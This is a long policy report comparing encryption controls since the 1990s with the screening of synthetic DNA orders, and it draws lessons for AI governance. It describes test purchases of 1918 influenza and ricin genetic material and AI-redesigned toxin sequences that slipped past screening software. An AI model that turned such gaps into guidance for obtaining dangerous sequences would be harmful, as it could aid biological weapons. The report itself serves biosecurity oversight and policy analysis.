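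Better data soon became available. Starting with the report for 2000, Congress has required the annual count of court-ordered wiretaps to include how often police encountered encryption and how often it prevented them from getting the content. The figures below come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts for 2000, Blaze for 2010, the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2012* (2013), The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) and the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* for 2015, and the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2025*.

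| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Police met encryption | Police could not decipher it | Undeciphered, as a share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 22 (7 from earlier years) | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

For more than a decade after the government relaxed the export rules, encryption barely affected wiretaps. Then the number of undeciphered wiretaps rose from 11 in 2015 to 101 in 2016, according to official figures reproduced in Chesbro on Security's *Wiretap Reports* (2017). Zuckerman Spaeder counted 383 for 2020, and the Administrative Office reported 533 for 2024.

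The timing suggests that availability mattered less than convenience. Anybody could download PGP in the 1990s, but most criminals, like most other people, did not bother. The numbers rose after phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default. WhatsApp, for instance, finished doing so for all its users in April 2016. This partly supports Freeh, because it suggests many criminals would have used an escrowed product if it had come with the phone.

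The wiretap reports probably understate how often encryption hinders investigations. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes the FBI official Amy Hess, who said agents do not pursue a wiretap if they expect the target to use encryption. The number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, which fits her account, although the Administrative Office attributes part of the latest fall to changes at two federal agencies. The counts also leave out foreign intelligence and locked phones that police have seized.

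However, police who cannot decipher a wiretap may still solve the case. Blaze argued in 2011 that investigators had adapted, because the readable text or the key is usually on a computer they can get into. The number of undeciphered wiretaps was zero when he wrote, so his optimism is somewhat less justified now. But the Administrative Office attributes 5,633 arrests to wiretaps in 2025, 3% more than the year before, even though there were 24% fewer wiretaps.

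The prediction that encryption would "devastate" policing was overstated. The US violent crime rate fell by more than a third between 1997 and 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a devastated police force, even though the fall probably had little to do with encryption. The National Research Council's committee made a better forecast in 1996. It expected encryption to make some police and intelligence work harder and thought the benefits would outweigh this.

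### What commerce gained and what weak ciphers cost

Encryption lets people send a card number over a network that strangers can read. US online retail sales grew from under $30 billion in 2000 to about $1.2 trillion in 2024, which is hard to imagine without encryption. But the end of export controls accounts for only part of that growth, because online shopping began while the controls were still in force, and Americans could already get 128-bit browsers.

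In 1997 NIST opened a public competition to replace DES, and the winner, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The process was nearly the opposite of Clipper's. Anyone could examine the candidates, foreigners could enter, and the government kept no keys. The NSA later approved AES for top secret information. A study commissioned by NIST estimated the benefit of AES to the US economy at $250 billion or more over about twenty years. NIST was paying for an assessment of its own work, so the figure deserves some caution.

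The weakened ciphers stayed in use long after the rules that had required them. In 2015, many web servers still supported 1990s export encryption for old browsers. That March, researchers disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker on the network between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit public key, the longest the export rules had allowed. Such a key was weak because public keys need to be much longer than symmetric ones. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted it although they had not requested it. For about $100 in rented computing, the attacker could work out the matching private key and then read or alter the traffic.

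More than a third of the servers with certificates that browsers trusted would hand out such keys. The affected browsers included those on Apple and Android phones.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May 2015, was a similar attack on the method Diffie and Hellman had invented for agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Roughly 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

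Companies patched their browsers and servers over the following weeks and months. There is no well-documented case of criminals stealing money through either flaw, so the main known consequence is the repair work. Spies may have used the flaws without disclosing it. The government meant its 1990s policy to weaken encryption for foreigners, but the policy also exposed Americans, fifteen years after the government dropped it.

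### How far the analogy with AI goes

The history of encryption is most relevant to AI models whose weights are already public, because developers cannot recall them, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP. Developers who have not released a model's weights can still shut it down, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

Encryption is also mainly defensive. It protects the person who uses it, and when a drug dealer uses it, the harm comes from the drugs. One exception is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. But an AI model can help an attacker break into the victim's computer, and it may help somebody make a weapon. The good outcome with encryption therefore gives little reassurance about the worst uses of AI. Police had years to adapt to encrypted calls, and a mistake meant a lost wiretap. If the first mistake with AI led to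 a pandemic, there might be no time to adapt.

One programmer could write PGP, and volunteers could rebuild it from paper, so to control it the government would have had to watch everybody who could program. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced AI models, so a government has a better chance of controlling the first appearance of an AI capability than it had with encryption. The falling costs that Toner describes limit how long this advantage lasts.

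Clipper also cost customers more than encryption software and protected them less, so they had no reason to choose it. People who use a closed AI model, by contrast, often get a more capable model than they could download, without having to buy the hardware. That makes central provision much easier to sustain in AI than key escrow was, at least while closed models stay ahead. Clipper's failure in the market is therefore weak evidence about whether users will abandon closed models.

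The Bernstein litigation is also an uncertain precedent for publishing model weights. The appeal judges who sided with Bernstein in 1999 stressed that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and they limited their decision to source code. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way. A court might still protect their publication, but it would need further reasons.

A single case cannot show what would have happened under another policy. Strong encryption might have reached most people sooner without export controls, or the slow growth of the internet might have delayed it anyway. Police might have solved more crimes with compulsory escrow, or a foreign intelligence service might have stolen the keys. Congress never made escrow compulsory and almost nobody used it voluntarily, so there are no records from which to estimate how many cases the stored keys would have helped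 solve or how often officials would have abused them.

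## Court records and intrusions: encryption since 2000

Clipper failed too early to show whether officials could have kept its keys safe. But in the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with a court order, and many other countries have similar laws. Spies have broken into some of these systems, and police have broken into companies that sold encrypted phones to criminals. Court files and official statements about these break-ins give a rough idea of what can happen when many people's private messages depend on one provider.

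### Spies in the wiretap systems

In 2004 somebody began tapping the mobile phones of more than 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network. The Intercept (2015) lists the prime minister and his wife, the mayor of Athens, cabinet members and journalists among the targets. The network's exchanges came with functions for lawful tapping. Vodafone had not bought the companion software for ordering and logging taps, so the intruders could use these functions without leaving the usual records. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair* (2007), thought the intruders had either broken in from outside or had help from an insider.

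The taps lasted seven to nine months. The European Court of Human Rights' *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* cites a minister's statement that they began in June 2004, while other accounts say August. In January 2005 a faulty update by the intruders stopped customers' text messages from arriving, which led engineers to the hidden software. Vodafone removed it in March, before police could trace the phones receiving the calls. Greek investigators later suspected the US embassy, but no court has convicted anyone, and nobody has established how many conversations the intruders recorded.

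The second case involves a backdoor that no government has admitted building. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which companies and government agencies used to encrypt traffic between offices. The firewalls generated random numbers using a method that the NSA had promoted, and cryptographers had warned since 2007 that its designer could have kept a secret for predicting those numbers. In 2012 an intruder altered Juniper's version so that a different secret would predict them, and whoever held that secret could read customers' encrypted traffic for about three years.

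Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that an unnamed national government was responsible, and Bloomberg reported the next year that the hackers were Chinese. How much traffic they read is not public. If the NSA did build the original weakness, the Juniper hack is the clearest known case of one state taking over another's secret access.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies. In 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. The FBI has since said that the intrusions began by 2019 and that the group stole information from well over a million Americans, according to Nextgov/FCW's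 *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). In February 2026 it was unconfirmed whether the hackers were out of American networks, though CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* quotes the head of the bureau's cyber division calling them "largely contained".

Salt Typhoon is mixed evidence that wiretap systems are dangerous, though opponents of lawful access often cite it as proof. A senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had reached the CALEA systems, but said these were only one of several targets and not always the way in. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that at two of the companies, the hackers were already exploring other parts of the network. Telephone companies keep call records to run their business, so much of the theft could have happened without CALEA.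 The wiretap systems added information about whom the United States was watching, which is very useful to a foreign spy agency.

The police keep such information too. In February 2026 the FBI found an intrusion into one of its own systems that stored records of whom surveillance targets had been calling. The breach exposed the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). A link to China is suspected but unconfirmed.

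In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the users' devices hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the messages. An FBI official instead recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that a company can open under a court order. End-to-end encryption would have protected what people said on the tapped calls, but not the records of whom they called.

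### Phones sold to criminals

Criminals have central providers of their own. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and a six-month contract in Britain cost about £1,500. French police found its servers in France, and from April 2020 they and Dutch police copied messages from handsets all over Europe. In June the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. Many switched to a rival, Sky ECC, which Belgian, French and Dutch police had already penetrated.

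The FBI went further and ran a provider itself. After it shut down an earlier provider, Phantom Secure, in 2018, a developer building a new encrypted phone, ANOM, offered it to the bureau in return for money and the chance of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police let criminals sell the phones to each other, and investigators secretly received a copy of every message.

| Service | Size | What police collected | Arrests announced |
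|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | More than 60,000 users | About 115 million conversations | 6,558 worldwide by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000 users | About 1 billion messages | 48 in Belgium on the first day, March 2021 |
| ANOM | About 12,000 devices | About 27 million messages | More than 800 by June 2021 |

These are the police forces' own totals, from different dates, and some of the people arrested may not have been convicted. The totals are also weak evidence about the drug trade as a whole. EU countries seized a record 419 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, which could mean that the police had become better at finding it or that there was more to find.

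Defendants have challenged the evidence in many countries, mostly without success. British law generally bars prosecutors from using intercepted messages in court. In February 2021 the Court of Appeal in London allowed the EncroChat messages because the French had copied them from storage on the phones, not while they were being sent. France treated its method as a defence secret, so defendants' lawyers could not check how reliably it had worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2024 that prosecutors could obtain the messages from France without a judge's approval if they could do the same for similar evidence at home. It also held that a criminal court must disregard evidence that is likely to be decisive if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively.

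Defendants in Australia argued that ANOM had illegally intercepted their messages. In December 2024, while the cases were still running, Parliament passed a law declaring that it had not, and the High Court upheld the law in October 2025.

These operations weaken the claim that police need a way into everyone's messages, since police read enormous numbers of criminals' messages without one. But the operations worked because the criminals had gathered on a few services that hardly anybody else used. Hacking every phone that runs WhatsApp would be a far greater intrusion, and no judge could reasonably say that most of its users are suspects. Criminals have also spread out since then, and Matrix, a service that police closed in December 2024, had only about 8,000 users.

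### What police and child-protection bodies count

Police measure how much encryption hinders them mainly by the evidence they cannot get. The wiretap reports provide one such count, and tallies of locked phones provide another, less reliable one. FBI leaders repeatedly said that encryption had kept the bureau out of nearly 7,800 phones in a single year. In May 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted many phones more than once, and The Washington Post put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

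Encryption probably does the most harm by making child abuse harder to detect. Companies such as Meta scan messages for known abuse images and report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that passes reports to police around the world. Meta cannot scan end-to-end encrypted messages in this way, and in December 2023 it began encrypting Messenger by default. Britain's National Crime Agency had estimated that encryption would eliminate 92% of the reports it received from Facebook. The British government said that reports from all companies together led to about 800 arrests a month and helped protect about 1,200 children.

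NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. The number fell partly because NCMEC had begun letting companies bundle related incidents into one report. Counted by incident, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, about 19% below the year before. NCMEC attributed much of the remaining fall to Meta's encryption.

This does not mean that 7 million more crimes went unpunished. Meta, then called Facebook, found that more than 90% of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was the same as, or very similar to, material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up over half. Meta had an interest in playing down the loss, but researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police were receiving more reports than they could handle and often could not tell which were urgent. Other signs of abuse remain visible despite encryption, including reports from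 users and suspicious patterns of contact between adults and children.

Still, a report of a familiar image can lead police to a person who is abusing a child, so police may miss abusers when such reports never arrive. The fall in reports shows that companies are detecting less, but not whether, or by how much, abuse has increased. A better measure would be the number of children protected and offenders convicted as a result of Meta's reports, before and after the change, but nobody has published figures that isolate the effect of encryption.

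### The order to Apple

Britain has tried to keep its access by placing a legal duty on the provider. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can open them when it receives a lawful demand. Its optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most of this data on the customer's devices.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read such data for customers anywhere in the world. The order was a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users, and in March it challenged the order.

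American officials objected, and the British government reportedly withdrew the notice. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that a second notice covered only "British users". Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing the government, points out in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that the phrase could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The same month, a court dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple reportedly brought another in August 2026.

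All this time, the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, stated that the government had given Apple a notice. The tribunal found that the government had not shown that admitting this would harm national security, partly because it inferred that officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a hearing will take place in the first half of 2027.

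The contents of the notice remain secret. New users in Britain still cannot turn the feature on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline as of late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The case shows how much today's encryption depends on central providers, even when users hold their own keys. Unlike PGP, Apple's Advanced Data Protection works only with a service that Apple runs, so the British government could pressure the company.

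### The case for lawful access and the reply

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Diffie and Blaze, made the best-known case against such demands in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued mainly that nobody had described a system that would give police access without creating serious new risks for everyone else.

| The case for lawful access | The reply in *Keys Under Doormats* |
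|---|---|
| A judge can authorise a search of a home, a parcel or a car, and online messages should be no different. | Access to messages means building a weakness into everybody's system, which criminals and foreign spies could also use. |
| Companies already protect very valuable secrets, so they could protect access keys too. | Stored keys would attract the best attackers. Police want access quickly, which makes it impractical to keep the keys offline or split them among several holders. |
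| Engineers could design a safe system if governments required it. | Modern systems delete keys after use, so that a thief cannot read old messages. Access would mean undoing this and adding complexity, which tends to create new flaws. |
| Elected governments and courts should set the limits, not technology companies. | Companies operate in many countries, and governments with weaker courts would demand the same access. |

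In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that providers silently add the police to a suspect's chat, which would leave the encryption unchanged and avoid one big store of keys. Companies and campaigners replied in 2019 that providers would have to deceive users about who was in the conversation, and that users could then never trust the app's list of participants. An attacker who gained control of the feature could also listen to anyone.

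The Greek and American intrusions support the warning about attractive targets, as does the theft of a Microsoft key that Chinese hackers used in 2023 to read email at more than 20 organisations. Apple, however, has held the keys to most customers' backups for years, and there is no public evidence that anybody has stolen them in bulk. A very capable company may be able to run such a system fairly safely, but a law that applied to every maker of a messaging app would also cover companies that are much worse at security.

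### The cases nobody knows about

Both sides argue from the cases that became public, which are probably a poor sample. The intruders in Greece were discovered because they broke the text-message service, and more careful ones might have gone on listening for years. Juniper took about three years to find the altered code, and Salt Typhoon had been active for about five years when investigators found it. Officials also keep weaknesses secret. In 2022 a report for CISA warned that attackers anywhere could readily compromise US telephone networks, but the agency withheld it for four years (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The number of known intrusions is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

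Crimes that encryption hides are missing for a similar reason. Police got rare evidence of them when they gained access to EncroChat messages, which the senders had thought were safe. In July 2020 the National Crime Agency said that it and its partners had averted more than 200 threats to life, many of which they would presumably have missed without the messages. But EncroChat's users paid £3,000 a year for a secret phone and are not typical users of encryption, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how much crime is hidden on WhatsApp.

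Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime can find some of the offences that police miss, though they work badly for murder and for the abuse of young children. No such survey exists for espionage, because people rarely know that a foreign agency has recorded their calls.

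## Test purchases and audits: gene synthesis

Outsiders can check gene synthesis companies more easily than telephone companies, whose defenses against spies they can rarely test. A researcher can order DNA that a company should refuse and see whether it arrives. Journalists and researchers have published several such test purchases since 2006, and the orders usually arrived.

### How a company screens an order

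DNA is a chain of chemical building blocks called nucleotides, which come in four kinds that scientists write as A, C, G and T. A customer uploads a sequence of these letters to a company's website, pays, and gets a tube of DNA in the post. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). Scientists who made the first infectious virus from synthetic DNA, in 2002, paid more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, as Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) note in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

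A careful company handles an order roughly like this:

1. Staff or software verify the customer's identity.
2. Software compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones, known as sequences of concern.
3. If there is a match, an expert looks at it. The company asks who employs the customer, what the DNA is for, and whether the customer has permission to work with the organism.
4. The company makes the DNA or refuses. It keeps a record either way, and reports an order that looks illegitimate to the authorities.

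Most customers go no further than the second step. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that recent standards share this tiered approach, with an identity check for every customer and questions about purpose only for flagged orders.

The comparison is difficult because related organisms share many genes. Under the US government's 2024 definition, reproduced on omb.report, a sequence is of concern if its best match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. Companies' software also varies considerably. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes most systems as ad hoc programs that individual companies built for themselves, so two companies can judge the same order differently.

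Short sequences are the hardest to screen. The shorter a piece of DNA is, the more likely it is to resemble both harmless and dangerous sequences, and the more false alarms an expert has to sort out. For this reason, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main screening association, screened only orders of more than 200 letters when *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall 2017) was written. The minimum has since come down as scientists have become better at joining short pieces into long ones.

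| Rule or tool | Shortest sequence screened |
|---|---|
| IGSC members' practice in 2017 | Just over 200 nucleotides |
| US framework of 2024, first stage | 200 |
| US framework of 2024, planned second stage | 50 |
| US policy of November 2026 | 50 |
| SecureDNA, a free screening system | 30 |

IGSC members handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, which is impressive for a voluntary scheme. Screening would not necessarily stop 80% of dangerous orders, because somebody planning an attack could look for a company that does not screen, while ordinary customers choose on price and speed. The figure also measures how much DNA the members make, not how well they check it.

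### Two free tools

Screening used to require a company to write or buy software and employ biologists to interpret the results. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* notes that as DNA gets cheaper, the biologists' time makes up more of the cost of each order. Companies that skip the checks can charge less. Customers may dislike screening by an outside firm, because the sequence of a new drug candidate can be a trade secret.

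SecureDNA, a system run by a Swiss non-profit foundation, deals with both problems mostly through cryptography. Its designers include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the inventors of the RSA public-key cipher. The company's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, scrambles each one with the help of several key servers, and sends them to a central database, which holds pieces of dangerous sequences scrambled in the same way. The database reports any matches, but its operators cannot read a harmless order and the company cannot read the list of dangerous sequences.

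Clipper's designers split each key between two government departments. SecureDNA divides its key into shares held by five servers, any three of which can together use the key, and replaces the shares every week or two. To steal the key, a thief would have to break into three servers between replacements. If three servers failed at once, however, every company that depended on the system would have to stop taking orders or stop screening them.

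Baum and colleagues, who built the screening system SecureDNA, ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.27% of them. Thirty refusals, or about one per 5,000 sequences tested, were false alarms, and the system missed none of the regulated sequences. The developers estimated that the servers would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run. These results show that screening can be cheap and inconvenience few customers. They are weaker evidence that it would catch an attacker, because the orders came from ordinary customers who presumably were not trying to get past it.

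The other free tool comes from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which publishes the code for anyone to use. IBBIS follows the open distribution model, since a company can inspect the screening program and run it by itself. SecureDNA is closer to central provision. It publishes the program that companies run but keeps the database central and secret, because an attacker who knew exactly what was being screened for could try to avoid detection. A small company in a country without screening rules can now use either tool, so the price of software is a much weaker excuse for not screening than it was ten years ago.

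### What the test purchases found

In 2006 The Guardian bought a 78-letter fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. The purchase showed that the supplier was not checking orders, but the newspaper was nowhere near having smallpox, whose genome has roughly 186,000 letters. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the purchase among the episodes that led companies to organise voluntary screening. For years afterwards, the IGSC's 200-letter minimum for screening would have exempted the same order.

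Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much larger test in October 2023 and published the results in 2024. Two graduate students placed the orders under the FBI's supervision, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. They ordered fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Together the fragments were enough to make the whole virus. UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre, reported that the students also obtained the genetic material for ricin, a poison. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, stresses in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that check orders for hazardous sequences filled them.

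A smaller purchase suggests that the problem continued after the publicity. In IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), biosecurity specialists describe having a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their office in a shared workspace in 2025 without being asked any questions. One purchase can't show how common this is, and specialists have more reason to publish a successful purchase than a refused one.

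The companies in the MIT test had a reasonable defence. Baum and colleagues, who include Esvelt, accept that no company could have known that others were supplying the remaining fragments. The companies had not broken a screening law either. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, written around the time of the test, noted that no country required companies to screen orders before filling them. But a company can ask why somebody wants part of the 1918 virus without knowing about other orders. Esvelt's complaint is partly that companies will ship such fragments without proof that a biosafety officer has approved the work.

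A delivered fragment proves that one company sold one piece of DNA to one customer, but it does not show which check failed. The software may have missed the match, or an employee may have seen the match and approved the order because the customer looked respectable. Better software would fix only the first problem. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a more informative design, planned for 2024 and 2025, in which testers vary the customer and the sequence and record the company's follow-up questions.

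Obtaining the fragment also does not show that the buyer could make a virus. Assembling the pieces and getting a working virus out of them takes skill and a laboratory. Baum and colleagues estimate that the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands since 2002. They also state that no credible and accessible pandemic virus is publicly known today. On that view, the test used the 1918 virus as a stand-in for something worse that scientists may find later.

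Esvelt helped develop SecureDNA, so he has an interest in showing that other screening fails. That is a reason to want an independent repeat, but it doesn't explain why companies sent 36 parcels. Even if half the companies had recognised the sequence and trusted the customer, the result would be poor for an industry whose main safeguard is supposed to be asking customers about such orders.

### When AI redesigns a toxin

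AI tools can now design proteins that differ from natural ones but may do the same job. This is useful for making medicines, but screening software that looks for resemblance to known toxins could miss a redesigned toxin, because its gene may not look much like theirs.

Before a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to produce altered versions of ricin and submitted the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Virtually all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, an official from the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

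They took the advice and told the people who could fix the problem. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science two years later. According to Microsoft, thousands of altered sequences had got past the screening tools. The tools' makers then updated their databases and adjusted their software. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that in a second trial the tools caught 97% of the sequences the researchers considered most dangerous.

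The 3% measures how often the altered proteins escaped detection, not an attacker's chance of success. The proteins existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. An attacker would need a version that both worked and escaped detection, and would have to make it to find out. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, and Baum and colleagues consider toxins far less important to international security than pandemic viruses. However, the trial tested the software under good conditions. A company that uses an old version, or ignores its warnings, will do worse than 97%.

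Companies took the result well. Integrated DNA Technologies, a large supplier that took part in the study, concluded that the industry has to keep testing its tools against new designs. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another supplier, co-wrote the study. He and his chief executive had already recommended in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that the industry borrow methods from computer security.

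The researchers handled this flaw much as computer security researchers usually do, staying quiet about it at first, which gave toolmakers an adaptation window. This approach suited screening because screening is software, even though the danger is biological, and a few toolmakers could repair it for many companies. Shevlane and Dafoe had doubted that the approach would work in biology because vaccines take so long to develop, but this repair didn't depend on a vaccine.

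The repair has held up fairly well so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Horvitz gave four patched tools altered sequences in much smaller pieces. Two could reliably detect pieces as short as 50 letters without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. He still thinks the field urgently needs other methods. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre explained that screening works best for proteins already known to be dangerous, and that a designer may eventually produce a harmful protein with no natural relative.

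### From guidance to rules

For most of this history, governments only gave advice. The US government issued voluntary guidance for synthesis companies in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that the later version also covered RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA), single-stranded molecules and the makers of benchtop machines.

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the first requirement, a framework under which scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy only from companies that screened. Companies had to state publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that they complied. They also had to check customers and orders, keep records, report suspicious orders and protect their computers, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The framework did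 not require anyone outside the company to verify compliance.

The first stage of the framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025 and the second on 13 October 2026. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* recounts that nine days after the first date, President Trump signed an executive order telling OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which makes up about a quarter of US work on human pathogens. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed the order's request for legislative proposals within 180 days, because an agency would need clearer authority from Congress to regulate private buyers.

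The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It applies the 50-letter minimum and will take full effect in October 2027. Its main improvement is that companies can no longer vouch for themselves. Suppliers must send orders to a screener that NIST has verified, and NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

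Buyers can be penalized as well. After a violation, a scientist's institution can immediately lose its federal funding and be ineligible for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. NTI's main criticism is that a company, private laboratory or individual without federal money can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to.

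Other critics had practical worries. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Esvelt also approved of the policy, but thought that some key wording was vague and that the 50-letter minimum left a gap. Executive policy is also easy to undo, as had just happened with the 2024 framework.

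Congress could make the rule general. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill, S. 3741, in January 2026, and the House has its own, H.R. 10197. Both have bipartisan support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The DNA companies may well be sincere, but they would also benefit from a law that made cheaper rivals pay for the same checks. Congress had not passed either bill by early December. NTI hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Both current bills lapse before then, so a member will have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

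Other countries are at different stages:

- Britain published guidance in October 2024. It asks providers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. It is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU. Fines could reach 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.
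- New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.
- China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.
- France added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled pathogens without telling suppliers how to screen for it, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out.

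An international technical standard for screening has also existed since 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls it the first that countries negotiated globally, but no country has to adopt it. American purchases may have more effect, because the United States buys perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want those customers will have to screen at least some of their orders. The EU proposal would have a similar effect in Europe, and goes further by covering private customers.

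### Machines in the buyer's own laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers are ordinary commercial products. In 2026 DNA Script expanded sales of its Syntax machine across India through a distributor, according to SelectScience's *dna script expands on-demand dna synthesis in india*. Syntax makes single strands of DNA, which laboratories routinely use for tests and experiments. The machine saves them a day or more of waiting and keeps their designs private.

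For now, laboratories mostly use benchtop machines to make short strands they would otherwise order. A laboratory that wants a whole gene will usually find it easier to buy one from a synthesis company. This limits the danger but does not remove it, because short strands can be assembled into longer ones. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who fund biosecurity work at Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new assembly methods mean screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough.

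Most of the machines do not screen what they make, according to Baum and colleagues. A manufacturer can add screening in two ways. The machine can store a list of dangerous sequences, but the list goes out of date and the owner may tamper with the machine. Alternatively, it can send each sequence to a server and wait for approval. This requires a connection and, unless the system uses something like SecureDNA's cryptography, shows the manufacturer everything the laboratory designs.

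Two new manufacturers told the interviewers for *Screening State of Play* that they were considering the second option. They also planned to be the only source of the chemicals their machines use. A sole supplier keeps some control after the sale, since it can notice unusual purchases and stop supplying a machine that somebody has stolen or disconnected.

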